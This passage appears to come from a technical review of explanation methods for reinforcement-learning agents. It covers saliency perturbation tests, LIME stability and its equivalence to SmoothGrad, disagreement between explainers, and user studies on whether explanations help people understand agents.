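Depending on the test, changing the colour of the patches took the method from one of the best to no better than chance, or the reverse. Black resembles the background of most Atari games, so a black patch makes objects vanish, while a grey patch adds a new object. Blurring, which some researchers adopted to avoid choosing a colour, had the same problem.

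No method did well on every version of the test, even though Huber and colleagues had tuned each one's settings to do well on it. The best method also depended on the output they measured: SARFA was best at finding what made the agent prefer its chosen action, while occlusion was best at finding what affected its estimate of future reward. The displayed score, for example, can affect that estimate because a high score is a good sign for the rest of the game, but it gives little reason to move left or right. SARFA was the only method that did not regularly highlight it.

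A researcher with access to the network can also run a sanity check by replacing its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and seeing whether the map changes. When Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the action, the original blur maps changed surprisingly little. Measuring only the chosen action's score, instead of all the scores, largely fixed this. The check can expose a bad method, but a method that passes can still produce incorrect maps.

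### Stability is not accuracy

LIME's coefficients can vary between runs, and Knab and colleagues point out that the reader often can't tell whether the variation comes from the explainer or the model. To separate the two, an analyst can first repeat the explanation for exactly the same input. If the agent is deterministic, any change must come from the explainer's sampling. Comparing slightly different inputs is worthwhile only after this check, and the explanation should change if the agent acts differently on them.

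Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a simplified LIME for continuous features is stable when it uses enough samples. It draws inputs a from a bell curve of width σ around x and fits a linear model without weights or a penalty. If e(x) is the resulting list of coefficients and M the steepest slope of the model anywhere, then

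$$\lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert \le \frac{M}{2\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Doubling σ therefore halves how much the explanation can change between two nearby inputs. But it also makes the explanation less local, so an analyst can increase stability just by describing a wider region. The guarantee also requires a limit on how steeply the agent's output can change, and an agent that jumps straight from "left" to "right" has no such limit. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is true, since an explainer that always named the arrow would be perfectly stable even if the agent ignored the arrow.

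They also proved that this version of LIME gives the same result, on average, as SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. The coefficient of feature j in both cases is

$$e_j(x) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_j, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

If the two methods agree about an agent, that is a useful check on the sampling but not independent evidence that the explanation is right.

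### When methods disagree

In practice, explanation methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from LIME and SHAP aren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

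Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. For two explanations and their k most important features,

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both lists}}{k}$$

One study applied six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to classifiers of tables, text and images. It measured rank agreement, which is the fraction of the top k features that two methods share and rank in the same position. For news articles, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same patches as features, but two gradient-based methods had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

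Measures of agreement need to be compared with chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on one data set that has only seven. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five features on average, so even high feature agreement on that data set means little.

They then showed pairs of explanations to about 25 other practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

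Some disagreements between the methods don't need to be resolved because the methods measure different things. The table gives results for the three vehicles, each written as (arrow, distance). The LIME and Shapley rows are for the first sign.

| Method | What the numbers measure | Arrow agent | Distance agent | Two-condition agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, action score | Share of logged actions that change | (½, 0) | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
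| Permutation, return score | Points lost per drive | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (5, 2.5) |
| LIME, very wide kernel | Effect on the turn, averaged over the other feature being visible or hidden | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| LIME, very narrow kernel, no penalty | Effect on the turn while the other feature is visible | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values for the action, marginal | Share in the difference from the average output | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
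| Shapley values for the action, conditional | How much the feature reveals about the turn | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Shapley values for the return, conditional | Points gained because the agent can see the feature | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Tree with one question, fitted to the log | A rule that reproduces the logged turns | arrow or distance | arrow or distance | arrow or distance |

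For the arrow agent, one row gives the arrow 0.5 for the action and another gives it 0 for the return, and both are correct. But if two analysts fit different trees to the distance agent, only one of the rules describes how the agent works, and a single query can show which one.

A practitioner with two conflicting explanations should check whether they explain the same output, hide features in the same way and cover the same cases. If they do, at least one contains an error, perhaps from too few samples.

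Another proposal, from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that different explainers agree about them more often. This produces a new model, so it can't help explain an existing agent, and explainers that agree can still all be wrong. Slack and others showed in 2020 that someone can deliberately build a model to mislead both LIME and SHAP.

### Do explanations help people?

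Explanations have helped people predict an agent's actions in some experiments but not in others, and people's own ratings do not reliably indicate when explanations helped. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. Most of these studies concern classifiers, but the few on agents seem to have similarly mixed results.

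Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran one of the most careful studies, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four targets to attack. One group saw saliency maps, a second saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it chose and, except in the control group, the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

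People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). The reward bars had a clear effect overall (p = 0.01), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.09). Only eight people noticed that the agent overestimated future penalties for hitting its own side, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars need an agent trained to estimate each type of reward separately, so they aren't a black-box method.

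The better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next and did not improve with practice in any group. At three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At another, 77% of all participants were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack a threatening tank. The longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds that seeing both explanations imposed a disproportionately heavy mental load. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

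Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students the easier question of which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. Only one of the agents relied on hint pixels. After watching ordinary videos, 35.5% of the students chose the right agent, and this rose to 58.1% after they watched videos with saliency maps added. Everyone watched the ordinary videos first, so a second viewing may account for part of the gain. But 67.7% correctly identified the hint pixels as the main source of information for the agent that relied on them, which they could hardly have learned without the maps.

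The tree-based explanations of Zhang and colleagues did improve prediction. Their participants also made a first attempt without an explanation, but having a second attempt can't account for the whole gain, because people did much worse with explanations based on past behaviour. Unlike Anderson and colleagues' participants, these participants could see an explanation while making their second prediction.

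*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested whether people could answer questions about what a team of agents would do. They did significantly better with the new explanations than with a baseline, and also rated them more highly. But for questions about which tasks could come next, the explanation listed the possible tasks, so the result shows mainly that people could read and use it. People don't always use such tools correctly. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people searched for clips of a driving agent by specifying a situation, and some confused "behind" with "in front of" when describing where the cars were.

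Some studies measure only participants' confidence. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants to rate statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves", which scored 4.00 on average. The paper interprets the ratings as a sign of strong trust. High ratings don't show that an explanation is true, because an owner who relied on the false tree for the distance agent would probably give one too.

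Ratings can also miss real differences. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then saw examples of how its behaviour had changed. Each group saw either the same board they had commented on, a random board, or a board chosen to show a striking contrast. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (4.98, 4.61 and 4.90 respectively), but the contrast group ended up with the best agents and was the most willing to let them act. It was also the only group in which the agents people chose to trust performed significantly better than the ones they didn't. People shown their own board again were the most convinced that the explanation showed what their feedback had done.

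Because studies with people are slow, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives the explanation to a language model and asks the model to predict the agent's decision in an unseen state. The agents play Crafter, an open-world survival game, and have different habits, so the model can't predict their decisions from general knowledge of the game alone. The paper's method gathers evidence with SHAP but treats it as potentially noisy. Before giving an explanation, the method checks the claims in it with tools that query the agent directly, for instance by editing a state and seeing what the agent does.

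The strength of such a prediction test depends on which unseen states it uses. If they all came from the usual route, the false tree for the distance agent would get a perfect score.
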